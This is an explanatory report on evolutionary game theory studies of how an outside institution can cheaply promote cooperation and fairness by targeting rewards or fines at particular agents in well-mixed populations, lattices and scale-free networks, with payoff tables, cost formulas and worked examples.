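# Targeting incentives at influential agents in networks: what it costs to promote cooperation, fairness and safe AI development

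## What does it mean to pay for cooperation in a network, and how is the cost counted?

A targeted incentive is a payment or fine that an outside institution applies to only some members of a population in order to change how the whole population behaves. Researchers study whom the institution should target when it knows something about who interacts with whom, and how much money a good choice saves. The institution has a budget and a goal, such as getting agents to cooperate, share fairly or take safety precautions, but takes no part in their interactions. Han and Tran-Thanh (2018), in *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, give as examples an international organisation that funds political parties whose policies it prefers, and a wildlife charity that decides when and how far to alter the animal populations of a region. Intervening once is rarely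 enough in either case, because members of the population keep adjusting to one another and the unwanted behaviour can return.

Most of this work uses evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how behaviours spread through a population when its members copy successful ones. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), a survey whose topics include races between AI developers, traces the field to a 1973 model of animal contests by John Maynard Smith and George Price. In these models, each agent plays a fixed strategy for a round, earns a payoff, and may then copy an agent that earned more. The institution controls only the incentive size θ, which it adds to an agent's payoff as a reward, or subtracts as a fine, after the games and before the copying. A reward promotes cooperation by raising a cooperator's payoff, which makes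 its neighbours more likely to copy it. Agents do not plan, so they never cooperate in order to collect the reward.

### The two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. Most network studies use a simplified version with a single free number b, the temptation to defect, which lies between 1 and 2. The payoffs to the agent in the row are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
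|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | 0 |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Simulations usually set b to 1.8. Two cooperators then earn 2 in total, while a cooperator paired with a defector earns nothing and the defector earns 1.8. Game theorists call this version "weak" because a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting; in the strict game, cooperating earns less. The simplification does not seem to matter much on regular grids, where *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* reports the same results when mutual defection has a small positive payoff.

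Fairness needs a different game. In the Ultimatum Game one agent proposes how to split a sum of 1, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection neither gets anything. Each agent is equally likely to find itself in either role, so a strategy has two parts: what to offer, and the smallest offer to accept. Cimpeanu, Perret and Han (2021), in *Promoting Fair Proposers, Fair Responders or Both?*, allow only a high and a low value for each part. That leaves four strategies, HH, HL, LH and LL, in which the first letter stands for the offer and the second for the demand. With a high value of 0.5 and a low value of 0.1, the average payoffs to the row agent are:

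| | HH | HL | LH | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **HL** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **LH** | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| **LL** | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why fairness needs help. No strategy earns as much against LL as LL does, so a population of low offerers who accept anything resists other strategies. A population of HH agents also resists LL, which earns only 0.25 against them. But HL earns exactly as much as HH among fair agents, so it can spread by chance. LL earns 0.70 against each HL agent, so it can invade once enough agents have switched to HL.

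Researchers measure fairness in this game as the share of agents who make high offers (HH and HL). The institution can reward all of these agents, everyone who demands a high offer (HH and LH), or only HH agents. In *Social Diversity Reduces the Complexity and Cost of Fostering Fairness* (2022), a later study of networks with hubs, Cimpeanu, Di Stefano and colleagues set the high offer at 0.6, roughly the value at which fair proposals were rarest without any payment, and checked their findings at 0.5. A "fair" offer in the study's main runs therefore gives the responder more than half.

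### Who meets whom

In the simplest case, a well-mixed population, every agent interacts with every other. All cooperators are then in the same position, so an institution can react only to how many of them there are.

A square lattice is a grid on which each agent plays with four neighbours, and the grid wraps round so that no agent sits on an edge. Han and colleagues used a grid of 100 by 100 agents. Neighbourhoods can differ in how cooperative they are, but every agent has the same number of neighbours, called its degree.

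In real social networks, links are spread less evenly. In a scale-free network, most agents have few links, while a small number of hubs have very many; the share of agents with k links falls off roughly as a power of k. The studies generate such networks in two ways, both of which add one agent at a time. *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019) describes both.

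- In a Barabási-Albert (BA) network, each newcomer links to existing agents with a probability proportional to the links they already have, so early, well-connected agents pull further ahead.
- In a Dorogovtsev-Mendes-Samukhin (DMS) network, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the agents at both ends of it. Agents with many links are more likely to sit at the end of a random link, so hubs grow just as they do in a BA network.

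The two methods give the same distribution of degrees but differ in clustering, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to have links with one another. Clustering is low in BA networks but high in DMS networks, as in many real social networks, because every newcomer to a DMS network forms a triangle of linked agents. Researchers can therefore compare the two to see how clustering alone affects the cost of cooperation. The simulations use an average of four links per agent in both networks, the same as on the lattice.

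### How agents copy one another

After each round agents revise their strategies under one of two imitation rules. Under the deterministic rule, an agent looks at all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of the best-paid one, if that neighbour earned more than it did. Under the stochastic rule, agent A picks one neighbour B at random, compares its own payoff f_A with B's payoff f_B, and copies B with the probability

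$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(f_A-f_B)/K}}$$

Physicists call this curve the Fermi function. K is the amount of noise, and most of the network studies set it at 0.1. At that value, A copies B with probability 0.5 if they earned the same, about 0.73 if B earned 0.1 more, and above 0.99 if B earned 0.5 more. A can also make the mistake of copying B when B earned less, with a probability of about 0.27 if the difference is 0.1.

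Papers on well-mixed populations use the same formula but replace 1/K with a selection intensity β, and A draws B from the whole population. When β is zero, neither payoffs nor rewards affect copying. Han and Tran-Thanh show that cooperation is then 50 per cent however much the institution pays, so the best plan is to pay nothing.

Cimpeanu, Perret and Han treat the deterministic rule as an approximation to the Fermi rule as noise shrinks to zero. The match is loose, because an agent under the noiseless Fermi rule copies any neighbour it happens to draw that has a higher payoff, whereas under the deterministic rule it always copies the neighbour with the highest payoff. All of a highly successful hub's neighbours therefore copy it at once under the deterministic rule, but only gradually under the Fermi rule.

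### Why hubs carry weight

A hub's influence in these models comes from how they calculate payoffs. An agent plays one game with each neighbour, and the network simulations add up the results to get the accumulated payoff. The alternative is the degree-normalised payoff, which divides that sum by the number of neighbours. Han's survey describes fitness in this second way, as an average over an agent's interactions.

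Suppose a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, 30 of whom cooperate, and one of its neighbours is a defector with two neighbours, both cooperators. If b is 1.8 and payoffs are added up over all links, the hub earns 30 and the defector 3.6, so the defector copies the hub. If payoffs are divided by degree, the hub earns 0.6 and the defector 1.8, so the hub is likely to change instead. Adding up payoffs lets agents with many links earn more and so be imitated more, which is the basis for the finding that scale-free networks support a good deal of cooperation without any payment.

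The same choice affects how large a reward is relative to an agent's income. A reward of θ = 5 more than doubles the income of the small defector's cooperating counterpart but adds only a sixth to the hub's income of 30.

### Three rules for choosing whom to pay

Every rule below requires the agent to already show the desired behaviour. The rules differ in what else the institution checks.

Under the population-based rule (POP), payment depends on the share x of the whole population that behaves as desired. If x is at or below a threshold p, the institution pays θ to every agent with the desired behaviour; otherwise it pays nobody. When p is 1, it pays every cooperator in every round.

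Under the neighbourhood-based rule (NEB), the institution pays an agent with the desired behaviour only if the share of that agent's neighbours who behave likewise is at or below a threshold n. Lattice studies often state n as a count from 0 to 4, and the 2019 paper on scale-free networks uses the name "local cooperation" for the rule. When the threshold is low, the money goes to isolated cooperators among defectors. A threshold share of 1 again pays all cooperators.

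Under the influence-based rule (NI), the institution pays an agent with the desired behaviour only if the agent is central enough in the network. Centrality usually means degree, though the 2022 fairness study also uses eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links with well-connected agents.

The studies define the NI threshold in two ways, and raising it makes fewer agents eligible under the first definition but more under the second. In the 2019 paper, Cimpeanu and colleagues divide an agent's degree by the largest degree in the network and pay if the result reaches the threshold. A threshold of 1 then selects only the biggest hub, and a threshold of 0 selects every cooperator. In the fairness study, Cimpeanu and colleagues rank agents by centrality and use the threshold as the share of top-ranked agents who qualify. In a network of 1,000 agents, a threshold of 0.001 selects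 one agent and a threshold of 1 selects them all.

*Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) adds to the confusion. Its formula divides an agent's degree by the number of other agents in the network, but the researchers describe a threshold of 1 as selecting the most connected agent. With that formula, the description is correct only if the most connected agent has a link to everyone. The description fits division by the largest degree, which is the sensible way to read their results.

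The three rules also require different information. POP requires one statistic about the population, while NEB requires knowing how each cooperator's neighbours behave in every round. NI requires only the pattern of links, which is very easy to obtain on a social media platform.

### Total cost and the two goals

Total cost is the sum of all the incentives the institution hands out. In a simulation where the institution rewards m_t agents in round t, that is

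$$\text{total cost}=\theta\,(m_1+m_2+m_3+\dots)$$

in the same units as the game's payoffs. Most of the network studies assume that an agent gains exactly what the institution spends. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, separate the two with an efficiency factor, so that spending θ may add more or less than θ to the agent's payoff.

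For a well-mixed population of N agents Han and Tran-Thanh calculate the expected total without simulating. They start with a single cooperator among defectors or a single defector among cooperators, each with probability one half, and work out v_i, the expected number of rounds the population spends with exactly i cooperators before one side takes over completely. The expected cost is

$$EC=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} v_i\,\theta_i$$

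where θ_i is what the institution pays out in a round with i cooperators. If it gives θ to each cooperator as long as there are no more than t of them, θ_i equals i times θ up to t and zero beyond. That is POP, with the threshold as a head count.

This sum is finite because the process ends. A simulation may never end on its own, and then the total depends on when the researcher stops it. Cimpeanu, Santos and Han ran 75 rounds under the deterministic rule and 500 under the stochastic one, and partly for that reason they decline to compare total costs between the two. In the lattice study of fairness, Cimpeanu and colleagues also stopped after 500 rounds. They argue that the choice hardly matters because spending by then is never more than 0.2 per cent of the total, but the last of 500 rounds would have exactly that share if the institution spent the same amount in every round. One of their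 own results is close to this case. When agents switched strategy at random 1 per cent of the time, the cheapest POP scheme that kept 99 per cent of offers fair cost 487,514. Giving all 10,000 agents the reward of 0.1 in all 500 rounds would cost 500,000, so running twice as many rounds would have roughly doubled the scheme's cost.

An institution can minimise cost by paying nobody, so the usual aim is to reach a required level of the desired behaviour while spending as little as possible. Han and Tran-Thanh write the required level as ω, a fraction such as 0.9, and look for the cheapest scheme that guarantees at least ω cooperation. Simulation studies run many combinations of θ and threshold, average the level of cooperation or fairness over the final rounds, discard the combinations that fall short, and keep the cheapest of the rest. Duong and Han (2021) frame the problem the same way in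 *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) describes this as the traditional framing and examines whether it also gives the population the highest welfare.

### A worked example: one hub, six leaves

The three rules give different results even on a small network, such as a star in which one hub is linked to six leaves that have no links to one another. Suppose b is 1.8, θ is 6, and agents accumulate payoffs and copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. The threshold is 0.6 for POP and 0.5 for NEB. NI rewards only the top-ranked agent, which is the hub.

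Suppose first that the hub and three of the six leaves cooperate. Four of the seven agents is 57 per cent, below the POP threshold, so under POP the institution pays all four. Under NEB it pays the hub, because only half of the hub's neighbours cooperate. It pays the cooperating leaves nothing, because each leaf's one neighbour is the hub, so 100 per cent of its neighbours cooperate. Under NI the institution also pays only the hub.

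If the hub defects and three leaves cooperate, the institution pays the three leaves under POP. It also pays them under NEB, since none of them has a cooperating neighbour. Under NI it pays nobody, because the only agent central enough is the hub, and NI can reward only hubs that already cooperate.

| Start | Rule | Agents rewarded in round 1 | Total cost | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and three leaves cooperate | No payment | 0 | 0 | All cooperate |
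| | POP | 4 | 24 | All cooperate |
| | NEB | 1 | 6 | All cooperate |
| | NI | 1 | 6 | All cooperate |
| Hub defects, three leaves cooperate | No payment | 0 | 0 | All defect |
| | POP | 3 | 42 | All cooperate |
| | NEB | 3 | 24 | All cooperate |
| | NI | 0 | 0 | All defect |

In the first case the money is wasted under every rule, because the cooperating hub earns 3 and a defecting leaf earns 1.8, so the defectors copy the hub without any payment. This result depends on adding up payoffs across neighbours. With degree-normalised payoffs, the hub would earn only 0.5 and copy a defecting leaf, and the remaining cooperators would defect a round later.

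In the second case the hub earns 5.4 by exploiting three cooperators. A reward of 6 lifts each of those leaves just above the hub, so the hub switches to cooperation and the population reaches the starting position of the first case. The institution then pays for a second, unnecessary round, in which it rewards four agents under POP but only the hub under NEB. That round accounts for the whole difference of 18 in total cost. With a θ of 5, the leaves stay below the hub's 5.4 and copy it. Everyone then defects, and the institution has spent 15 under either rule.

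## What does it cost to pay every cooperator?

In the star network, the institution wasted money by paying for one round too many. Paying for too long is also the main problem in a well-mixed population. There, the institution can choose only the size of the reward and the number of cooperators at which it stops paying. The cheapest scheme of this kind is the benchmark for targeting.

### How large the reward must be

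Han and Tran-Thanh calculate the answer for 100 agents who play a strict Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating costs an agent c = 1 and gives its partner b = 2. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 each, a defector earns 2 from a cooperator and leaves it with −1, and two defectors earn nothing. Game theorists call this version the donation game. Averaged over everyone an agent can meet, a defector earns more than a cooperator by

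$$\Delta=c+\frac{b}{N-1}$$

which is 1.02 here, however many agents cooperate.

Random changes of strategy are so rare in the model that one strategy takes over completely before the next change arrives. The population is therefore unanimous almost all the time, and a cooperation level of 99 per cent means that everyone cooperates 99 per cent of the time. If the institution pays θ to each cooperator while there are at most t of them, the Fermi rule leads to these odds of finding everyone cooperating rather than defecting:

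$$\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}=e^{\beta\,(t\theta-(N-1)\Delta)}$$

(N−1)Δ, here 101, is the total disadvantage that cooperators face over all the steps from one cooperator to 99. The rewards must outweigh it, and only the product tθ matters. At β = 0.1 the institution reaches 99 per cent cooperation by paying 5 to each of up to 30 cooperators, or 40 to each of up to four. With a reward of 1 it cannot reach even 50 per cent, because t would have to be 101.

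High cooperation targets are expensive when selection is weak. If the institution pays all cooperators whenever the population is mixed, the smallest reward sufficient for 90 per cent cooperation is 1.04 at selection intensity β = 1, 1.24 at β = 0.1, 3.24 at β = 0.01 and 23.2 at β = 0.001. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* states the direction of this dependence incorrectly, although its formula agrees with Han and Tran-Thanh's.

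### When to stop paying

The smallest threshold that reaches the target looks like the thrifty choice, and it can be by far the most expensive one. With θ = 5 and β = 0.1, the cost formula from the previous section gives these totals:

| Institution pays while cooperators number at most | Long-run cooperation | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 8.6 million |
| 91 | over 99.9% | 173,000 |
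| 99 (always) | over 99.9% | 239,000 |

With a threshold of 30, the institution stops paying as soon as a 31st agent cooperates, and defectors regain their advantage. The number of cooperators falls back to about 30, the institution starts paying again, and this repeats thousands of times before the remaining 70 agents happen to cooperate. With a threshold of 91, only the last few agents have to start cooperating without incentives, and the institution spends 28 per cent less than if it always paid.

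Han and Tran-Thanh attribute the saving to cooperators being able to maintain themselves once they make up about 90 per cent of the population. This slightly overstates the case, because a defector still earns 1.02 more than a cooperator at that point. But copying is noisy. At β = 0.1, a step towards cooperation is 0.90 times as likely as a step back, so chance often carries the population to full cooperation. At β = 1 the ratio is 0.36, and stopping payments early is likely to fail.

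In the reported results, the cheapest threshold was intermediate at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and always 99 at β = 1. The cheapest threshold fell as θ increased and rose with the required level of cooperation.

### The expected cost of rewards and fines

An institution can also fine defectors. Duong and Han give the expected total cost of rewarding all cooperators, E_r, and of fining all defectors, E_p, in a mixed population:

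$$E_r=\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(n_{1,i}+n_{N-1,i})\,i \qquad E_p=\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(n_{1,i}+n_{N-1,i})\,(N-i)$$

This is the cost sum from the previous section, with the expected number of rounds at i cooperators split into n₁,ᵢ, for a population that starts with one cooperator, and n_{N−1,i}, for one that starts with one defector. The last factor is the number of agents the institution pays or fines in a round with i cooperators. The incentive θ affects the total cost both as the cost per agent and through the n terms, because a larger incentive changes how long the population stays mixed.

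Three agents are enough to see this. Let c = 1, b = 1.8 and β = 10, so that Δ is 1.9, and let the institution pay θ = 2.16. A cooperator then earns 0.26 more than a defector, and when one agent copies another the change favours cooperation with probability 0.93. Starting from one cooperator, the population spends 4.81 rounds on average with one cooperator and 4.48 with two. Starting from one defector, the figures are 0.33 and 4.81. The averages of the two starts are 2.57 rounds with one cooperator and 4.64 with two, so

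- rewards cost 2.16 × (1 × 2.57 + 2 × 4.64) = 25.6
- fines cost 2.16 × (2 × 2.57 + 1 × 4.64) = 21.1

Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, the preprint of the same work, reduce the three-agent case to a short formula, which makes it easy to vary θ:

| θ | Time with everyone cooperating | Total cost of rewards | Total cost of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
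| 1.85 | 25% | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| 1.90 | 50% | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| 1.94 | 70% | 26.4 | 25.2 |
| 2.16 | 99.5% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| 2.59 | 99.9999% | 29.2 | 23.3 |

An institution that wants 70 per cent cooperation needs a reward of only 1.94, but a reward of 2.16 costs less in total and produces 99.5 per cent cooperation. The larger reward shortens the mixed period from 8.9 rounds to 7.2, which saves more than the higher payments add.

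This happens only when selection is strong enough. Below a critical β, the total cost rises steadily with θ, so the smallest sufficient incentive is the cheapest. Above it, the total rises, falls and rises again, so the institution has to compare the smallest sufficient incentive with the one at the bottom of the dip. For rewards in this game, the critical β is 5.75 with three agents and 3.04 with 50. Duong and Han prove that there is only one dip for populations up to a certain size, and they checked numerically that this size is at least 100. They conjecture that there is only one dip for populations of any size.

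The dip occurs because cooperators and defectors earn the same at θ = Δ, so the population drifts while the institution keeps paying. In the limit of very strong selection, a reward just above Δ costs 40 per cent less than a reward of exactly Δ for a population of 100. When selection is very weak, the population drifts whatever the institution does, and both costs approach N²θ(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)). Doubling the population from 100 to 200 then multiplies the cost by about 4.5. Cost grows this fast because at most one agent changes strategy in a round while the institution pays every cooperator, so these totals are not comparable with those from network simulations in which many agents change strategy at once.

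Rewards are cheaper than fines when θ is below Δ and more expensive when it is above. Any target over 50 per cent requires a θ above Δ, so an institution that cares only about its budget should prefer fines for all such targets, provided that a unit of money buys as much punishment as reward.

The formula understates the cost of rewards in two ways. It counts no costs once everyone cooperates, which is right for fines but assumes that an institution paying rewards stops at that moment. It also gives equal weight to the two starting points, although a population that cooperates 99.5 per cent of the time will nearly always start its next episode from a single defector. Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, acknowledge the second problem and keep the equal weights because they make the mathematics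 tractable. With long-run weights, the three-agent example costs 21.5 with rewards and 11.9 with fines.

### First carrot, then stick

As cooperation spreads, rewarding every cooperator costs more and fining every defector costs less, so an institution that can count cooperators can save money by switching between the two. Duong and colleagues let it choose whichever costs less in each round. Switching does not change long-run cooperation, because a reward of θ and a fine of θ shift the payoff gap by the same amount. In the three-agent example, the institution always rewards a lone cooperator or fines a lone defector, and the total cost falls to 15.6, from 25.6 with rewards alone and 21.1 with fines alone.

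The saving from mixing rewards and fines grows with the population size, N. If the two are equally efficient, the mixed scheme's cost grows with N², while the cost of either incentive alone has an extra logarithmic factor. With 100 agents and very weak selection, the mixed scheme costs 27 per cent as much as rewards alone. The institution switches from rewards to fines when cooperators reach half the population, or two thirds if a unit of money buys twice as much reward as punishment. With 100 agents, it should use only one instrument if that instrument is at least 99 times as efficient as the other.

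Xiaojie Chen and three colleagues had already proposed a switching policy in 2015, called "first carrot, then stick". As Duong and colleagues summarise it, the institution rewards cooperators until their share passes a threshold, then punishes defectors. The policy established cooperation at lower cost and under a wider range of conditions than rewards or punishments alone, in both well-mixed and spatial populations. Duong and colleagues also prove that choosing the cheaper of reward and punishment never costs more than using either one throughout. They have not combined switching with Han and Tran-Thanh's idea of stopping before everyone cooperates.

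### Uniform incentives on a network

On a network, neighbours can help sustain cooperation, which leaves less for the institution to do. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses the donation game on regular networks, where every agent has k neighbours. The institution pays a cooperator μ for each interaction, or kμ per round. If it uses fines instead, a defector loses the same amount. The analysis assumes weak selection and no random changes of strategy, and the institution stops once the share of defectors has fallen to a tolerated level ε.

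The payment required depends on how agents update their strategies. The table shows the four update rules studied, with amounts for b = 2, c = 1 and k = 4 in brackets.

| Update rule | Smallest μ that makes cooperation spread | Cheapest μ |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth: neighbours compete, by payoff, to fill a random vacancy | c − b/k (0.5) | 2(c − b/k) (1) |
| Imitation: a random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, by payoff | c − b/(k+2) (0.67) | 2(c − b/(k+2)) (1.33) |
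| Birth-death: an agent picked by payoff replaces a random neighbour | c (1) | 2c (2) |
| Pairwise comparison: a random agent compares itself with one random neighbour | c (1) | 2c (2) |

Under pairwise comparison, the stochastic imitation rule from the previous section, the regular network does not reduce the required incentive. The institution must cover the whole cost of cooperating, as in a large well-mixed population, where Δ approaches c.

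The cheapest incentive is the same for rewards and fines and stays constant over time, so the institution need not monitor the population to set it. It is always twice the minimum, which follows from how Wang and colleagues measure cost. Their index is

$$J=\int_0^{t_f}\frac{(kNp\mu)^2}{2}\,dt$$

where p is the share of agents whom the institution pays or fines, and t_f is the time when it reaches the target. The bracket is spending per unit of time, and squaring it penalises concentrated spending: 100 in one period counts as much as 10 in each of 100 periods. If m is the minimum incentive, cooperation spreads at a speed proportional to μ − m, so the index is proportional to μ²/(μ − m), which is smallest at μ = 2m. Plain spending would be proportional to μ/(μ − m), which keeps falling as μ grows. An institution that simply adds up its payments, as in the rest of this literature, would find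 no such optimum in this model and would pay as much as the weak-selection approximation allows.

Wang and colleagues find that fines are cheaper than rewards if the initial share of cooperators is larger than ε, the share of defectors that the target allows, and that rewards are cheaper if it is smaller. Starting from 50 per cent cooperation with a target of 99 per cent, the cost index for rewards is about 18 times that for fines. Starting from 10 per cent with a target of 80 per cent, it is about 40 per cent lower for rewards than for fines. An institution that wants near-universal cooperation will therefore find rewards cheaper only if there are almost no cooperators at the start.

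They also simulated square lattices, random graphs, small-world networks (made by rewiring a tenth of the links at random) and scale-free networks. They report that the incentive from their theory had the lowest cumulative cost in all of them, though it did not reach the target fastest. The comparison between fines and rewards also held in the simulations.

The scale-free result comes from a scheme that pays per interaction, so a cooperating hub with 50 links collects 25 times as much as a cooperator with two. Because this already resembles paying by degree, the result does not show how a flat payment per agent performs when hubs are present. Cimpeanu and colleagues fault earlier work on low-cost incentives for neglecting the diversity of real social structures. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their results hold under stronger selection. They also use only the population-wide share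 of cooperators, and suggest that an institution could do better by looking at the number of cooperators in each neighbourhood.

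## When does it pay to look at an agent's neighbours first?

On a network where everyone has the same number of links, no agent is better placed than another to influence the rest, so any saving from targeting must come from what an agent's neighbours are doing. Han and colleagues looked for such a saving on their 100 by 100 grid, using the weak Prisoner's Dilemma at b = 1.8 and agents who copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. Each agent started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability. The researchers ran every combination of reward and threshold 50 times, for 200 rounds, and averaged the results over 50 further rounds. Agents never switched strategy at random, so once everyone cooperated, they all kept cooperating and the institution stopped paying.

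The population-based rule produced high levels of cooperation only when its threshold was above about 85 per cent, which means paying nearly all cooperators nearly all the time. When the institution stopped paying at 25 or 50 per cent cooperation, the population fell into the same stop-and-start cycle as in the well-mixed case. The neighbourhood-based rule reached full cooperation at a threshold of three, where the institution pays a cooperator only if at most three of its four neighbours cooperate. This was much cheaper than paying everyone.

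### What happens at the edge of a cluster

The payoffs on the grid explain the saving. Each agent plays four games, and its total depends only on its own strategy and on how many of its neighbours cooperate:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator earns** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Defector earns** | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

Cooperators need no help where a large block of them meets a large block of defectors along a straight line. A cooperator on the line has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.8, so it copies the cooperator, and the line moves one row into the defectors' territory every round.

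A lone defector among cooperators is far more dangerous. It earns 7.2, the most any agent can earn without a reward. Its four neighbours earn 3 each and the cooperators behind them earn 4, so all four neighbours copy the defector. The number of defectors grows from one to five in the next round and to 13 in the round after.

Suppose that only one defector remains on the grid and that the reward is 5.5, the amount that Han and colleagues used to illustrate the neighbourhood-based rule. The choice of whom to pay then has these effects:

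| Whom the institution pays | Agents paid | Cost of the round | Defectors in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All cooperators, if they make up at most 75% of the population | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperators with at least two defecting neighbours | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour | 4 | 22 | 0 |
| All cooperators | 9,999 | 54,995 | 0 |

The four cooperators next to the defector decide the outcome. If they are rewarded, they each earn 8.5, the defector copies one of them, and everyone cooperates. Without the reward, they become defectors. The other 9,995 cooperators have only cooperators as neighbours, so no defector can copy them, and paying them a reward of this size achieves nothing.

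The third row of the table shows why a threshold of two fails. The defector's neighbours each have three cooperating neighbours, one too many to qualify for payment. After they defect, the institution starts paying, because four other cooperators now have two defecting neighbours each. The payments win back the four agents who have just defected, but defection has already spread one step further out. Two rounds after the start, the grid contains five isolated defectors instead of one. In the simulations, thresholds of two or less led to a mixture of cooperators and defectors that the institution had to maintain with payments in every round.

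The neighbourhood-based rule saves little at the beginning of a simulation. When half the agents cooperate at random, only one cooperator in 16 has four cooperating neighbours, so the institution pays the other 15. With a reward of 5.5, it spends about 25,800 in the first round, against 27,500 if it pays all cooperators. As cooperation spreads, paying all cooperators costs more each round, up to a ceiling of 55,000, while the neighbourhood-based rule costs less because fewer cooperators have a defector next to them. When 100 defectors remain, well apart from one another, the institution pays 2,200 under the neighbourhood-based rule and 54,450 if it pays all cooperators.

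### How large the reward must be

Payments inside a cluster do have one use, which shows up when the reward is smaller. Suppose that the institution pays every cooperator and that one defector remains. The cooperators next to the defector earn 3 + θ, and those behind them earn 4 + θ. Three outcomes are possible:

- If θ is below 3.2, the defector's 7.2 is the highest payoff in sight, and its neighbours copy it.
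- If θ is between 3.2 and 4.2, the neighbours go on cooperating because the agents behind them earn more than the defector. But the defector itself earns more than any of its neighbours, so it never changes. With a reward of 4.1, the institution pays nearly 41,000 a round for as long as it continues and never removes this one defector.
- If θ is above 4.2, the neighbours earn more than the defector, which switches to cooperation.

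For any temptation b, the last boundary is 4b − 3. Han and colleagues found that the institution needs a larger reward, of at least 4b − 2 (5.2 when b is 1.8), when it pays only cooperators with a defecting neighbour. Simulations with other values of b and other population sizes confirmed both conditions.

The difference comes from cooperators with more than one defecting neighbour. Suppose two defectors have a single cooperator between them, everyone else on the grid cooperates, and the reward is 5. The middle cooperator earns 2 + 5 = 7, slightly less than the 7.2 that each defector earns. If the institution pays every cooperator, the middle agent's two cooperating neighbours earn 9, so it copies them and keeps cooperating. If the institution pays only cooperators next to a defector, those two neighbours earn 4, so the middle agent copies a defector. Meanwhile, the two original defectors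 switch to cooperation because their other neighbours earn 8. Defection has moved to the middle agent. It disappears one round later in this small example, but on a crowded grid Han and colleagues saw patterns of this kind repeat without end when the reward was between 4.2 and 5.2. In that range, paying every cooperator is cheaper.

These rewards are large. An agent who cooperates with four cooperators earns 4 in total, and the institution has to pay each cooperator at the border more than that on top of its income. Targeting greatly reduces the number of payments but makes each one about a quarter larger.

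### "At least one" or "exactly one"?

In their 2023 paper on scale-free networks, Cimpeanu and colleagues describe the result a little differently. They credit the lattice study with showing that the best policy is to support cooperators with exactly one defecting neighbour, and they found the opposite on their own networks. Han and colleagues had tested and recommended paying cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour.

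Rewarding agents with at least one defecting neighbour can cost less than rewarding only those with exactly one. With two defectors on either side of a cooperator and a reward of 5.5, the first policy rewards seven agents, including the one in the middle, and everyone cooperates after one round at a cost of 38.5. The second policy skips the middle agent, who earns 2 and defects. The institution then has to reward four more agents in a second round, which raises the total to 55.

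The "exactly one" version does identify the agents who determine whether the incentive succeeds. Raising the threshold from two to three adds only the cooperators with exactly one defecting neighbour, and the population then reaches full cooperation instead of needing a permanent subsidy. Raising it from three to four adds only the cooperators with no defecting neighbours, which raises the cost.

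Han and colleagues also asked whether an institution could do better if it knew every agent's income. In one scheme, the institution pays a cooperator only if its best-paid neighbour is a defector who earns more than it does, and the payment covers the gap plus a small margin. Cooperators along a straight border with defectors would receive nothing, since they already earn more than the defectors opposite. A second scheme adds a further payment wherever a defector would otherwise copy another defector. Both schemes were only slightly cheaper than paying a fixed amount to every cooperator with a defecting neighbour, so most of the saving came from knowing where the defectors were.

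### Fair proposers, fair responders or both

In the Ultimatum Game the institution also has to choose between rewarding high offers, high demands, or only agents who combine the two. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared these targets on a lattice in their 2021 study. (The later study of fairness on networks with hubs describes this work as covering well-mixed populations too, but the simulations in the 2021 preprint are all on the lattice.)

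Paying only HH agents, who make high offers and reject low ones, was cheapest in almost all cases and produced the most fairness. This fits the game's payoffs, since LL agents, who offer little and accept anything, do well against HL agents but badly against HH agents. If the institution rewards all high offers, part of the money supports HL agents, whom LL agents can exploit.

The best place to spend the money also changes. The cheapest neighbourhood threshold in this game was 25 per cent, against 75 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On a grid with four neighbours, the institution therefore pays a fair agent only if at most one of its neighbours is fair in the same way. In a population of HH and LL agents only, the payoffs point in the same direction. With j HH neighbours,

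$$\text{HH earns } 1+0.25\,j \qquad\qquad \text{LL earns } 2-0.25\,j$$

A lone LL agent among HH agents earns less than its neighbours and tends to disappear even if no incentive is paid. A lone HH agent among LL agents is behind by the same amount, earning 1.0 against their 1.75, and needs a reward to survive. Fairness therefore needs support where fair agents are locally rare, whereas cooperation needs it where cooperators are locally common, because a defector earns most there.

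The case for the strict target was weaker when agents often changed strategy at random, because it became cheaper to reward a broader group of agents who were fair in only one role. In their later fairness study, Cimpeanu and colleagues explain that this randomness lets several strategies coexist in the same cluster, so rewarding partly fair behaviour can reinforce it. LH agents, who offer little but demand a lot, can help by reducing what LL agents earn. An LL agent earns only 0.05 from each game with an LH agent, compared with 0.25 from each game with an HH agent, and frequent random switching means some LL agents are always present.

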